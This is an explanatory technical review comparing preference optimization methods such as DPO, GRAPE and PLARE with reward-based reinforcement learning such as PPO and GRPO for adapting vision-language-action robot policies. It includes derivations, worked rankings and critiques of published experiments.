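# Preference optimization or task-reward reinforcement learning for adapting pretrained robot policies

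## The two routes and how they differ

A generalist robot policy is a single neural network that can attempt many tasks by turning camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Most recent examples are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Their developers start with a vision-language model trained on internet text and images, then train it further on large collections of robot demonstrations. OpenVLA, an open-source VLA with seven billion parameters, is typical. At each time step, it takes one camera image and an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate", and outputs a small arm movement and a signal to open or close the gripper.

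Pretraining of this kind gives a policy breadth but rarely makes it dependable at a particular task. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that the released OpenVLA performed poorly on their simulated pick-and-place task, and they trained it on 140 demonstrations of the task before most of their experiments. The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which engineers record successful demonstrations and adjust the network to make the recorded action more likely in each recorded situation.

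A well-known weakness of imitation is that errors compound. A small slip takes the arm to a position that no demonstration contains, where the policy's next action is less accurate, and the arm drifts further off. The same team measured this effect in OpenVLA after SFT on 16,000 demonstrations. The policy succeeded in 78% of attempts under training conditions, 34% when the arm started from an unfamiliar pose, and 29% when the object jumped to a new place partway through the attempt. Performance had levelled off by about 16,000 demonstrations, although the team tested up to 64,000. A motion-planning program produced the demonstrations. Human demonstrations, which include mistakes and recoveries, might have taught the policy somewhat more about correcting itself.

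Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) point out in *π∗0.6* that a policy trained by imitation can at best match its demonstrations, which also limits its speed to roughly that of a person steering a robot by remote control. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note in *GRAPE* that robot datasets mix demonstrations from people who gave different weight to finishing the task, to safety and to cost, without labeling which priorities each demonstration reflects.

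Adapting a pretrained policy means training it further until it does one task reliably or does it the way a particular user wants. Two routes go beyond imitation, and both use rollouts, which are a policy's attempts at the task, good and bad. Preference optimization trains the policy on pairs of behaviours, with one in each pair marked as better. Task-reward reinforcement learning scores each of the policy's attempts and trains it to score higher. The score often records little more than whether the attempt succeeded. In the pick-and-place task above, the policy received 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1.0 for placing it.

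### The shared objective

On paper, the two routes pursue the same goal. Write ζ for a rollout, r(ζ) for its reward, π for the policy in training and π_ref for the reference policy, a frozen copy of the policy at the start. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\zeta\sim\pi}\big[r(\zeta)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\zeta)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\zeta)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own rollouts. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The number β sets the weight of this penalty. Zhang and colleagues state this objective for robot rollouts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) had already used it for language models, where the penalty keeps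 the model close to text on which the reward is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Amin and colleagues add that, in robotics, taking many training steps on the same stored data is risky without such a restraint.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(\zeta)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\zeta)\,\exp\!\big(r(\zeta)/\beta\big)$$

The optimal policy reweights the reference policy's action probabilities by reward, and Z is the constant that makes the new probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference policy grasps a mug by the rim 90% of the time and by the handle 10% of the time, and the handle earns a reward of 1 while the rim earns 0. The optimal policy uses the handle 23% of the time with β = 1 and 86% of the time with β = 0.25, because a smaller β weakens the penalty for departing from the reference policy.

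### From comparisons to a training loss

The formula is hard to use directly because computing Z requires summing over every possible rollout. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, eliminates Z in three steps.

1. Take logarithms of the solution and solve for the reward. This gives r(ζ) = β log[π\*(ζ)/π_ref(ζ)] + β log Z, so the reward of a rollout is, up to a constant, a measure of how much more likely the optimal policy makes it than the reference policy did.

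2. Assume that comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which dates from 1952. Under this model the probability that a judge prefers rollout ζ_w to rollout ζ_l is σ(r(ζ_w) − r(ζ_l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Equal rewards give a coin toss, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

3. Put the first expression into the second. Only the difference between two rewards appears, so the constant β log Z drops out. Then choose the policy that makes the observed preferences most probable, which means minimising

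$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\zeta_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\zeta_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\zeta_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\zeta_l)}\right)\right]$$

where π_θ is the network in training. For a language model ζ is an answer to a prompt. When ζ is a whole rollout, Zhang and colleagues call the result trajectory-wise preference optimization (TPO), and each log-ratio becomes a sum, over the steps of the rollout, of the log-ratios of the single actions. Training needs no separate reward model and no new rollouts. Each update pushes towards a wider gap between the two log-ratios, so that the better rollout gains probability relative to the worse one, and it pushes hardest on the pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round.

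Several of the derivation's assumptions hold less well for robots. Z is the same for both rollouts only if they began from the same situation with the same instruction, and Liu and colleagues note that such pairs are hard to get in robotic tasks. The derivation also treats the entire rollout as the policy's choice, but the policy chooses only the actions, and friction and slippage also affect what happens next. A clumsy attempt therefore sometimes succeeds by luck, and the loss then reinforces every action in it.

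The choice model matters too. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) considers a task where reward comes only at the goal. Two short clips that both end before the goal have equal reward, so a choice model based on reward predicts that people will pick either one with equal probability, even if the arm moves towards the goal in the first and away from it in the second. A person would readily pick the first. The paper therefore assumes that people judge how good the actions were relative to the best available, rather than how much reward the clip contains. This assumption leads to a loss of much the same form, again built from the policy's own log-probabilities.

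The loss also does not guarantee that good behaviour becomes more likely in absolute terms, since it depends only on the margin between the two rollouts. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that in language models the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers can both fall, with the rejected one falling faster. The lost probability may shift to behaviour that neither example contains. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, claim to prove that DPO does not converge to the optimal distribution given in the original paper. It seems safest to treat DPO as equivalent to the shared objective only in an ideal case, with the right choice model and unlimited suitable pairs.

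### Practice with PPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for the other route, approaches the objective by trial and error. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a repeated cycle of running the current policy to collect a batch of experience, estimating how good each action was, and adjusting the policy over a few passes through that batch. The updated policy then collects the next batch.

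An action's advantage is an estimate of how much better things went after it than they usually do when the policy starts from that state. A second learned function, the value function, predicts the usual result. The advantage is the sum of the rewards over the next several steps and the predicted value of the state reached, minus the predicted value of the state before the action. A single reward at the end of a long task can therefore affect the estimated advantage of an early movement.

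PPO then raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers that of the rest, within limits. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the batch, and let Â be its estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

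With ε = 0.2, if a good action had a probability of 10%, raising it above 12% brings no further gain. On seven simulated control tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit.

The clip limits how far the policy moves from its previous version, which changes with every update, whereas the reference policy in the shared objective stays frozen. In language-model training, practitioners usually combine the two by subtracting the KL penalty from the reward before running PPO, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as the standard approach. Robotics work does not always do this. In the OpenVLA study by Liu and colleagues, the DPO loss includes a term for the reference policy, but the PPO loss does not. Running PPO without that term is equivalent to setting β to zero in the shared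 objective, so the policy can drift far from its starting point over many small updates. It may lose bad habits this way, but it may also lose pretrained skills that the reward does not measure.

PPO's obvious drawback is its need for new data. Every update in on-policy training requires fresh samples from the current model, which the textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists as a disadvantage. Sampling from a language model takes computing time, but a physical robot has to carry out the task, and somebody usually has to put the objects back afterwards. Zhang and colleagues said they avoided reinforcement learning with VLAs because of the cost of collecting enough trajectories and the difficulty of defining a reward.

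### Policies that give no exact action probability

Both losses need the probability of an action under the policy. This is easy to compute for OpenVLA, which sorts each number in a motor command into one of 256 bins and outputs the bins as tokens, the way a language model outputs words. The probability of the command is therefore the product of the token probabilities.

Many newer policies instead generate movements from random noise. A diffusion policy refines the noise in several steps into a smooth, continuous movement, and a flow-matching policy does something similar by following a learned direction from noise to action. Such networks handle fine motion well, but they do not output the probability of the resulting movement. When a diffusion policy adds fresh noise at each step, many different paths can lead to the same movement, and adding up the probabilities of all of them is not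 feasible. A flow-matching policy carries each noise sample along one fixed path. Integrating along that path gives a probability, and a diffusion model can be converted to the same form, but the calculation takes a lot of computation to repeat at every training update. This affects PPO as much as DPO, because PPO's ratio ρ uses the same probabilities. Amin and colleagues, whose π∗0.6 model uses flow matching, give this as a reason why policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, are hard to scale to modern VLAs.

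The usual substitute in preference optimization comes from image generation, where Wallace and colleagues introduced it in 2024 as Diffusion-DPO. It replaces the log-ratio with a difference in denoising loss. Carried over to robot actions, the procedure is as follows. Take an action from the preference pair and add a known amount of random noise. Have both the current network and the frozen reference network predict the noise, and measure each one's squared error. If S(a) is the reference network's error minus the current network's error on action a, so that a positive value means the current network has improved, the loss is

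$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta'\,[\,S(a_w)-S(a_l)\,]\big)$$

averaged over noise levels, with β′ absorbing the constants. For flow matching, the error in the predicted direction takes the place of the error in the predicted noise.

Denoising error can substitute for the missing log-ratio because it is closely tied to probability. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) explains that a standard lower bound on a diffusion model's log-likelihood splits into weighted denoising errors at the different noise levels, so an improvement in those errors approximates the log-ratio. It is still an approximation, which *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) traces to an upper bound on the loss one would ideally minimise.

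It also inherits DPO's dependence on the margin between the preferred and rejected samples. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) shows that the loss can fall even while the network's error rises on both samples, provided that it rises faster on the rejected one. This flaw is potentially more serious in a robot, where a slightly worse grasp may drop the object, than in image generation, where a slightly worse picture may pass unnoticed. However, evidence from images cannot establish how often it would cause problems in robots.

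### Signal and data source

Descriptions of the two routes often conflate the choice of training signal with the choice of data source. The signal is either a comparison between behaviours or a reward for each one. In batched training, engineers collect many rollouts, retrain on the stored data and perhaps repeat. On-policy training uses only rollouts that the current version of the policy has just produced. DPO usually uses stored data and PPO fresh data, but robotics has examples of all four combinations of signal and data source.

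| | Batched training | On-policy training |
|---|---|---|
| **Comparison** | GRAPE, which applies TPO to ranked rollouts | Reinforcement learning on a reward model learned from comparisons |
| **Reward** | RECAP, the training method of π∗0.6, which uses labels of success and failure | PPO with a success reward |

The two routes differ less sharply than they appear to in the table. GRAPE is designed to imitate on-policy methods by collecting new rollouts from the latest policy in every round, so it differs from PPO partly in how much training happens between collections. It ranks the rollouts by a computed score rather than human judgement, and that score depends partly on whether the task succeeded. Preference pairs can therefore contain the same information as a success reward, or they can contain a person's judgement of how the task was done, which a success label leaves out. Whether preference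 training can teach style depends a good deal on which of these the pairs contain.

Keeping the two choices apart matters most when reading head-to-head results. For example, Lambert reports that several language-model studies found reinforcement learning slightly better than DPO, and that a leading explanation is that ordinary DPO trains on text from earlier or other models. Variants of DPO that generate new answers during training reduce this disadvantage while still learning from comparisons.

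The robot study by Liu and colleagues has the same difficulty. Their PPO learned from rewards on fresh rollouts, while their DPO learned from stored pairs ranked using the same sparse reward. PPO did better, and the team conjectured two reasons: the reward was too coarse to separate good trajectories from slightly worse ones, and the stored data differed from what the policy encountered when it acted. The first reason concerns the signal and the second concerns the data source. The two methods differed in both, so the experiment does not show which one mattered. Finding out would require training with comparisons and with rewards on the same rollouts, or giving DPO new pairs from the current policy as often as PPO gets new attempts.

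## GRAPE: training on ranked rollouts

GRAPE set the pattern for preference training of VLAs. When it appeared in November 2024, nobody had reported success in training a VLA by reinforcement learning, according to Zhang and colleagues. The obstacles they cited were the resources that rollouts require, the difficulty of defining a reward, and the tendency of algorithms such as PPO to collapse when the reward is numerically inaccurate. The team instead trained on comparisons between rollouts. They used software to rank the rollouts because people need time and expertise to judge them.

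Later work adopted much of this design. For example, *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) samples several outputs for the same camera image and instruction, scores them with a separate model, and trains the policy to prefer the highest-scoring output over the lowest. The paper describes this method as similar to GRAPE's.

### From rollouts to preference pairs

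One round of GRAPE has six steps.

1. **Sample.** OpenVLA, after SFT on demonstrations, attempts each task several times.
2. **Split into stages.** A vision-language model divides the task into stages, such as grasping a grape, moving it to a bowl and dropping it in.
3. **Write costs.** Image-recognition models locate keypoints, such as the centres of the grape and the bowl. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then writes short Python functions that take the positions of the gripper and the keypoints and return a cost. One of these functions adds a cost whenever the gripper comes within 0.1 units of an obstacle.
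4. **Score.** A formula combines the costs with the policy's own likelihood for the rollout and a success flag.
5. **Rank and pair.** The rollouts for each task go in order of score. Each of the top m forms a pair with each of the bottom m, which gives m² pairs.
6. **Train.** The policy trains on the pairs with the TPO loss and then supplies the rollouts for the next round.

The score in step 4 starts from the written costs. Let C be one cost in one stage, τ the tolerance below which it does not count, and w its weight. The cost part of the score is

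$$R_{\mathrm{ext}}(\zeta)=\prod_{\text{stages}}\exp\Big(-\sum_{\text{costs}} w\,\max(0,\;C-\tau)\Big)$$

The score equals 1 when every cost is within tolerance and falls towards 0 as the costs grow. Zhang and colleagues chose a product over a sum so that problems in an early stage would count against the stages that depend on it. However, multiplying exponentials is the same as adding their exponents, so the order of the stages makes no difference. For example, a bump while reaching for the grape lowers the score as much as an equally costly bump over the bowl.

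The full score is

$$R(\zeta)=\lambda_1\log\pi(\zeta)+\lambda_2R_{\mathrm{ext}}(\zeta)+\lambda_3 I(\zeta)$$

where I is 1 for a successful rollout and 0 otherwise. The first term is the log-probability that the policy itself gives to the rollout. The team included it on the view that the policy, as well as an outside judge, should confirm that a rollout is good. It has two side effects. An unusual success ranks below a familiar one, and, because every further action adds another negative number to the sum, a long rollout tends to rank below a short one.

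### A worked ranking

Suppose a robot has to put a carrot on a plate with a cup in the way, and the policy makes six attempts. The scores below use GRAPE's published weights (λ₁ = 0.01, λ₂ = 0.01, λ₃ = 2), and all other values are invented.

| Rollout | What happened | log π(ζ) | R_ext | Success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Placed the carrot but brushed the cup | −120 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.803 |
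| B | Placed the carrot and cleared the cup | −150 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.509 |
| C | Placed the carrot after two missed grasps | −180 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.205 |
| D | Dropped the carrot beside the plate | −130 | 0.6 | 0 | −1.294 |
| E | Never grasped the carrot | −160 | 0.2 | 0 | −1.598 |
| F | Knocked the cup over | −210 | 0.1 | 0 | −2.099 |

With m = 3, each of A, B and C forms a pair with each of D, E and F, so six rollouts yield nine pairs. At the start of training, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so both log-ratios in the TPO loss are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. If training later brings A's log-ratio to +4 and D's to −6, the margin with β = 0.1 is 1 and the loss for that pair falls to 0.31.

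In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used five rollouts per task and paired only the best with the worst, which corresponds to m = 1. In the example, that would leave only the pair A and F. The policy would then learn from the rollout that brushed the cup, even though B completed the task without touching it.

A outranks B because the cost term is small. R_ext never exceeds 1, so with a weight of 0.01 it can add at most 0.01 to the score, while success adds 2. The team reports choosing the weights so that the three terms would contribute about equally, but they cannot do so under the published formula. Yet leaving the cost term out of the ranking reduced average success in simulation from 43.1% to 36.8%. Perhaps the code scales the term differently from the formula, or small changes in which pairs are chosen shift the result by several points.

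TPO treats each rollout as a whole, so the pair of A and D also penalises what D did well before the carrot fell, including its grasp. *STARE-VLA* (Xu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) criticises TPO for this and compares rollouts one stage at a time instead. For example, a comparison of two placements counts only if the stage before it succeeded, so a failed placement does not penalise the grasp. The method still needs written rules to determine where each stage ends and how well the robot performed it.

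### Results on the robot and in simulation

The February 2025 revision of the GRAPE paper reports a test on a Franka arm in which each policy attempted 30 tasks ten times each. The baselines were OpenVLA after SFT alone, OpenVLA after SFT followed by ordinary step-wise DPO, and Octo, another open-source robot policy, after SFT. The table gives success rates in percent, and its second row combines two of the paper's visual categories.

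| Tasks | GRAPE | OpenVLA, DPO | OpenVLA, SFT | Octo, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain (4) | 67.5 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 20.0 |
| New backgrounds and clutter (8) | 55.0 | 42.5 | 35.0 | 5.0 |
| Unfamiliar objects (4) | 52.5 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Different actions (7) | 35.7 | 30.0 | 24.3 | 4.3 |
| Reworded instructions (4) | 50.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 0.0 |
| Left and right (3) | 46.7 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
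| **All 30 tasks** | **50.3** | **39.3** | **32.3** | **5.7** |

The in-domain rates come from only 40 attempts per policy. GRAPE succeeded 27 times and DPO 20, a gap that chance could plausibly produce. Over all the tasks, GRAPE succeeded 151 times and DPO 118, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. The gain was uneven, and on the instruction to stack a carrot on blue plates, GRAPE succeeded six times out of ten while OpenVLA after SFT succeeded eight.

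GRAPE needed little robot time. The team collected 320 demonstrations for SFT. For the preference stage, the policy attempted each of 15 tasks five times, and the team kept 30 of the 75 rollouts, which is consistent with pairing the best and worst rollout from each task.

In SimplerEnv, a simulator built to predict how policies will perform on real robots, average success rose from 29.5% after SFT to 43.1% with GRAPE, while DPO reached 33.7%. On LIBERO, another simulated benchmark, the gain over SFT was only 2.7 points. The 51.79% increase in in-domain success given in the paper's abstract is the average of two relative gains, from 45% to 67.5% on the robot and from 28% to 43% in SimplerEnv.

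An ablation in SimplerEnv replaced GRAPE's ranking with random pairs of one success and one failure, so the pairs carried no more information than a success label. Average success was 34.6%, about 5 points above SFT, and the full ranking added another 8.5 points. More than half of GRAPE's gain in simulation therefore depended on how the ranking separated rollouts with the same outcome. Removing the success flag from the full ranking lowered the average to 34.4%, so the remaining terms, the costs and the likelihood, could not replace it.

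Later rounds of the loop helped much less than the first. Average success was 43.1% after one round, 44.8% after two and 44.9% after three. The main simulation result comes from the first round, which used only rollouts from the SFT policy. Most of the measured benefit thus came from batched training on stored rollouts, even though the team designed the loop to imitate on-policy learning.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. In December 2025, Xu and colleagues reported 98.0% success on SimplerEnv after SFT, stage-wise preference training and PPO. Their tasks may not match GRAPE's, and their result does not separate the effect of preference training from that of SFT and PPO, but GRAPE's 43% clearly no longer indicates how well a fine-tuned VLA can perform on SimplerEnv.

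### Safety and speed as ranking criteria

Zhang and colleagues also trained variants that favoured safety or efficiency. For the safety variant, they lowered the tolerance for collision costs, so that smaller costs reduced a rollout's score. According to the project page, they then selected safe rollouts by score and trained the SFT version of OpenVLA on them with TPO. For the efficiency variant, they lowered the tolerance for path costs.

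The team tested both variants on the robot and in simulation, with OpenVLA after SFT as the baseline. The safety variant reduced the collision rate by 37.44% and the efficiency variant shortened rollouts by 11.15%, both relative reductions averaged over the two settings. Another version of the paper reports a 44.31% reduction in collisions, so the exact size of that effect is uncertain.

Comparing the efficiency variant with SFT overstates the effect of the efficiency objective. On the robot, an average rollout took 142.3 steps after SFT, 131.7 with ordinary GRAPE and 125.8 with the efficiency variant. Ordinary GRAPE, which has no efficiency objective, therefore achieved almost two-thirds of the reduction, perhaps because the likelihood term already favours short rollouts, or because a policy that makes fewer mistakes finishes sooner. The collision figure also uses SFT as its baseline, so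 it includes the effects of both the safety objective and preference training in general. With the safety objective, rollouts took slightly longer than after SFT, at 146.1 steps.

In one demonstration, the robot had to pick up a white box and put it in a black pot with an obstacle between them. OpenVLA failed after SFT. The GRAPE model trained for task completion succeeded but hit the obstacle, and the one trained for safety went around it. This is good evidence that preference training can change how a robot does a task, but the avoidance came from an explicit collision cost, which a reinforcement learning method could also use as a penalty.

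### What the cost argument left out

Seventy-five rollouts is a modest amount of practice, which supports the claim that GRAPE needs little robot time. Zhang and colleagues did not test the claim that reinforcement learning would have needed too much, because they ran no reinforcement learning baseline. They could have trained on the same 75 rollouts using rewards, or given a reinforcement learning method a fixed amount of robot time. They could also have trained a policy to imitate only the best-ranked rollouts, which would have shown whether GRAPE benefited from the bad examples or just from more good ones.

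Others have since tested parts of the argument. Liu and colleagues compared PPO and DPO in simulation, and *FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included TPO and the reward-based method of π∗0.6 in a comparison on one real robot.

GRAPE still required people to specify a reward. The score R(ζ) assigns a number to every rollout, as a reward function does, and in principle PPO could maximise it directly. People had to choose the weights and tolerances, define success for each task, and write the prompt for GPT-4o. The prompt includes a worked example with a carrot and a plate, requires grasping to be a separate stage, and warns against path costs for deformable objects such as towels. The team lists the manual tuning of tolerances as a limitation because it may introduce subjective bias and require domain expertise.

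The functions that GPT-4o wrote also need checking. One, for the last stage of putting a grape in a bowl, has the comment "Ensure the grape rests in the black bowl," but the code measures the distance from the gripper to the bowl and ignores the position of the grape. A robot could drop the grape on the table, move its empty gripper to the bowl and incur almost no cost. The success flag would catch this error but not a similar one in a collision cost, because a rollout can succeed and still hit something.

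Ranking does make some specification errors less harmful. Once the software has formed the pairs, the TPO loss uses only which rollout ranked higher, not by how much. A badly scaled score that orders the rollouts correctly therefore gives the same training data as a well-scaled one, whereas PPO would be sensitive to the scale. But a poorly chosen weight on one of the score's terms can still change the order, as it did for rollouts A and B.

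### PLARE: asking a vision-language model to compare

A more direct way to get comparisons without human labelling is to show a vision-language model two attempts and ask which is better. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called PLARE. It draws pairs of short segments at random from recorded attempts and takes the first, middle and last frame of each. Gemini, Google's vision-language model, is given the frames and a one-sentence task description. It describes and compares the two sequences, then outputs a preference. PLARE discards ties and trains the policy on the remaining labels with the contrastive preference loss of Hejna and colleagues.

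This procedure needs no keypoints, cost functions or tolerances. On four simulated tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, the team used 2,500 recorded episodes, about half of them successful, and obtained 10,000 comparisons in roughly ten hours. Between 20% and 30% of the labels were wrong. The policies still averaged 70.0% success, compared with 51.9% for plain imitation and 78.3% for the same loss with correct labels. The errors lowered success most on the task of sweeping an object into a hole, where the policies reached 65.5%, compared with 84.0% with correct labels.

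The study also compared training directly on preferences with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses the same labels to train a reward model and then applies reinforcement learning. RL-VLM-F reached 61.7%. This result favours direct training, but only for stored data. RL-VLM-F was designed for a policy that keeps practising, and here it had no new attempts to learn from. Luu and colleagues suggest that its reward model would need further tuning in this setting.

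PLARE's evidence about adapting generalist policies is indirect. Its policies were small networks trained for single tasks, and in simulation they received object positions from the simulator instead of camera images. The real-robot tasks were lifting a banana and opening a drawer, with ten trials per method. PLARE had the highest success rates, but the team calls the tasks relatively simple.

Its labels also miss different errors than GRAPE's costs do. Three frames can show that a drawer is further open at the end than at the start, but they may miss a brief knock against a cup in between. A collision cost evaluated throughout the rollout would register the knock, but only if the cost included the cup.

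Even the one-sentence description requires some specification work. For the sweeping task, Luu and colleagues asked Gemini which segment better achieved the goal "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole." For the safe door, the goal was to open it "as large as possible". Both phrases specify how to measure partial progress, much as a shaped reward would.

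## PPO against DPO in simulation

GRAPE's developers argued that reinforcement learning would need too many rollouts, but never tried it. A simulator weakens that objection because a simulated attempt takes only computing time. In May 2025, Liu and colleagues trained OpenVLA on a simulated pick-and-place task with PPO, DPO, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm popular for language models. PPO did best, and the team recommends it over the other two for VLAs. The comparison is useful, but DPO had a poor training signal.

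### The experiment

The task used a simulated WidowX, a small robot arm, in the ManiSkill simulator. For each attempt, the simulator picked one of 16 objects and one of 16 table surfaces, placed the object and a yellow plate randomly, and instructed the policy to put the object on the plate. Every method trained OpenVLA with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small additional matrices. Each algorithm had two runs with different random seeds.

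Liu and colleagues put most of their engineering effort into PPO. Their value function reuses OpenVLA's network and adds a small output layer. Training with a separate value network produced similar rewards but was 35% slower and used 83% more memory. Warming up the policy on 140 demonstrations roughly halved the number of simulated steps PPO needed, although PPO reached similar performance without the warm-up. One pass over each batch of rollouts worked as well as several. With these choices, the main runs converged in about 42 hours on a single A100 GPU.

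The paper plots results for PPO, DPO and GRPO but doesn't state their success rates, so PPO's lead over DPO is hard to quantify. It describes both DPO and GRPO as struggling to learn the task. The detailed numbers compare PPO with SFT on 16,000 demonstrations, the baseline whose weaknesses motivated the study. The table gives selected success rates in percent, averaged over three seeds.

| Test condition | SFT | PPO |
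|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 78.1 | 93.8 |
| Unseen table surface | 71.9 | 84.4 |
| Strong visual noise | 50.5 | 66.7 |
| Unseen objects | 45.3 | 71.4 |
| Unfamiliar starting pose of the arm | 33.9 | 79.7 |
| Object moved during the attempt | 28.6 | 74.5 |

PPO's lead is largest in the last two rows, where the policy has to recover from situations that are not in the demonstrations. On unseen tables, both policies lose about a tenth or less of their success rate, so most of PPO's lead there was already present under training conditions.

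PPO overtook the SFT policy on unseen objects and tables after about 400,000 simulated steps. The 16,000 demonstrations used for SFT averaged around 20 steps each, or roughly 315,000 in total. PPO therefore needed a similar number of steps, but the policy generated them by practising instead of copying a motion planner. GRAPE's preference stage on the real robot used 75 rollouts, and practice on PPO's scale would cost far more on a physical arm than in a simulator.

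### PPO against GRPO

GRPO has no value function. It runs a group of rollouts and scores each one by how far its rewards are above or below the group's average, divided by the spread of the group's rewards. Liu and colleagues suspected that this works less well in robotics because each action changes the state the next action starts from, which may make the scores unstable. If a group mixes objects and starting positions, a rollout can also beat the average simply because its object was easy to grasp. The team tried starting all rollouts in a group from the same state, but that version fell short of PPO too.

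The published formula for one GRPO variant appears flawed because it averages only the non-zero rewards. Suppose one rollout grasps and places the object, earning 0.1 and then 1.0, another grasps and drops it, earning 0.1, and a third never touches it. The average of the three non-zero rewards is 0.4. The first rollout gets a score of about +0.7 for its early actions, the second gets −0.7, and the third gets 0 because it has no reward to normalise. Training on these scores would favour never touching the object over grasping and dropping it. PPO also outperformed a variant that includes the zeros and so avoids this problem, which means the flaw alone does not explain why GRPO did worse.

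PPO does not always outperform GRPO. *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) trained an agent to follow written directions through buildings, and GRPO reached 81.9% success against 80.0% for PPO. The paper attributes GRPO's higher success rate to the reward, which scores the whole route and gives PPO's value function no step-by-step signal. In the pick-and-place task, the separate reward for grasping gave PPO an intermediate signal.

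### What DPO had to learn from

For DPO, Liu and colleagues used GRAPE's TPO loss but not its ranking. They dropped the collision and path costs and the likelihood term, and ranked rollouts only by the reward that PPO also received. They did this for fairness, which is reasonable when comparing two optimizers, but the ranking they left out had produced more than half of GRAPE's gain in simulation.

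The team's first explanation for DPO's poor result was the coarse reward, which distinguishes only three outcomes: failing to grasp, grasping without placing, and placing. If 50 rollouts include 30 with no grasp, 15 with a grasp but no placement, and 5 successes, then 550 of the 1,225 possible pairs are ties, and DPO can learn nothing from them. The reward also scores a smooth success the same as a success after three slips. Xu and colleagues make a similar complaint about TPO in general, that a preference between success and failure ignores differences in quality among partly successful rollouts.

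The coarse reward cannot be the whole explanation, because PPO learned well from the same one. PPO also used the timing of each reward. Suppose the value function predicts a future reward of 0.4 while the gripper hovers above a carrot, 0.8 once it holds the carrot, and 0.1 after it drops the carrot beside the plate. Closing the gripper gives an immediate reward of 0.1, so its one-step advantage is 0.1 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.5. Letting go too early has an advantage of 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7. PPO therefore encourages the grasp and discourages the early release, whereas TPO would penalise both. Wu and colleagues, who developed a rival preference method, describe this as diluting the signal for each state.

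This suggests a third explanation, that TPO assigns credit too crudely. The experiment cannot separate it from the other two. Training on pairs of short segments, or on pairs that compare one stage at a time, would have been a fairer test of learning from comparisons.

The choice of pairs may also have hurt DPO's results. Pairs from the same starting state are hard to get on a real robot, but a simulator can restart from the same state repeatedly. The team did this for GRPO, but their appendix does not specify whether the DPO pairs shared a starting state, how many pairs there were, or which policy produced the rollouts. If paired rollouts started from different states, some probably ranked higher because their object was easier. The paper reports several design tests for PPO and several versions of GRPO, but only one version of DPO.

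Su and colleagues order training losses by how much information about the reward each requires, which helps explain why this setting favours PPO. PPO requires the reward's value, while DPO requires only the outcomes of comparisons, so DPO is useful when nobody can write down the reward. In Liu and colleagues' simulator, the exact reward was available for every attempt, and turning it into comparisons could only discard information.

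No person compared rollouts in this experiment. A user might prefer the gentler of two successful placements, but the ranking treats them as equal and the test counts only success. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), by contrast, scores task success and satisfaction of a user's preference separately. The experiment with PPO and TPO is therefore evidence about how the two methods use a known reward, but not about what human comparisons can convey.

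### Behaviour missing from stored rollouts

The team's other explanation is that the stored data differ from what the policy encounters once it acts on its own. This difference can prevent learning altogether. Suppose an object is best picked up from the side, and the reference policy does so in 1% of its rollouts. The probability that 50 stored rollouts contain no side grasp is 0.99^50, or about 61%, and in that case DPO has no example to favour. Reducing this probability to below 5% would take about 300 rollouts.

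PPO starts with the same odds, since its first batch comes from the same policy. It gains an advantage once it can build on partial success. Suppose the policy grasps an object in 10% of rollouts and places it correctly in 10% of those, so 1% of rollouts succeed. A store of 100 rollouts contains no success with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. Suppose instead that PPO collects the 100 rollouts in two batches of 50 and trains between them. The first batch almost certainly contains a grasp, which earns a reward. If training on it raises the grasping rate to 90%, then 9% of rollouts in the second batch succeed, and the chance of seeing no success in either batch is about 0.5%. PPO's clipping would spread such a large improvement over many small updates, but the principle is the same.

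The argument depends on collecting a second batch from a policy that has already learned to grasp, and this doesn't require a numerical reward. A preference method could rank the rollouts with a grasp above those without one, train on the pairs, and collect the second batch from the improved policy.

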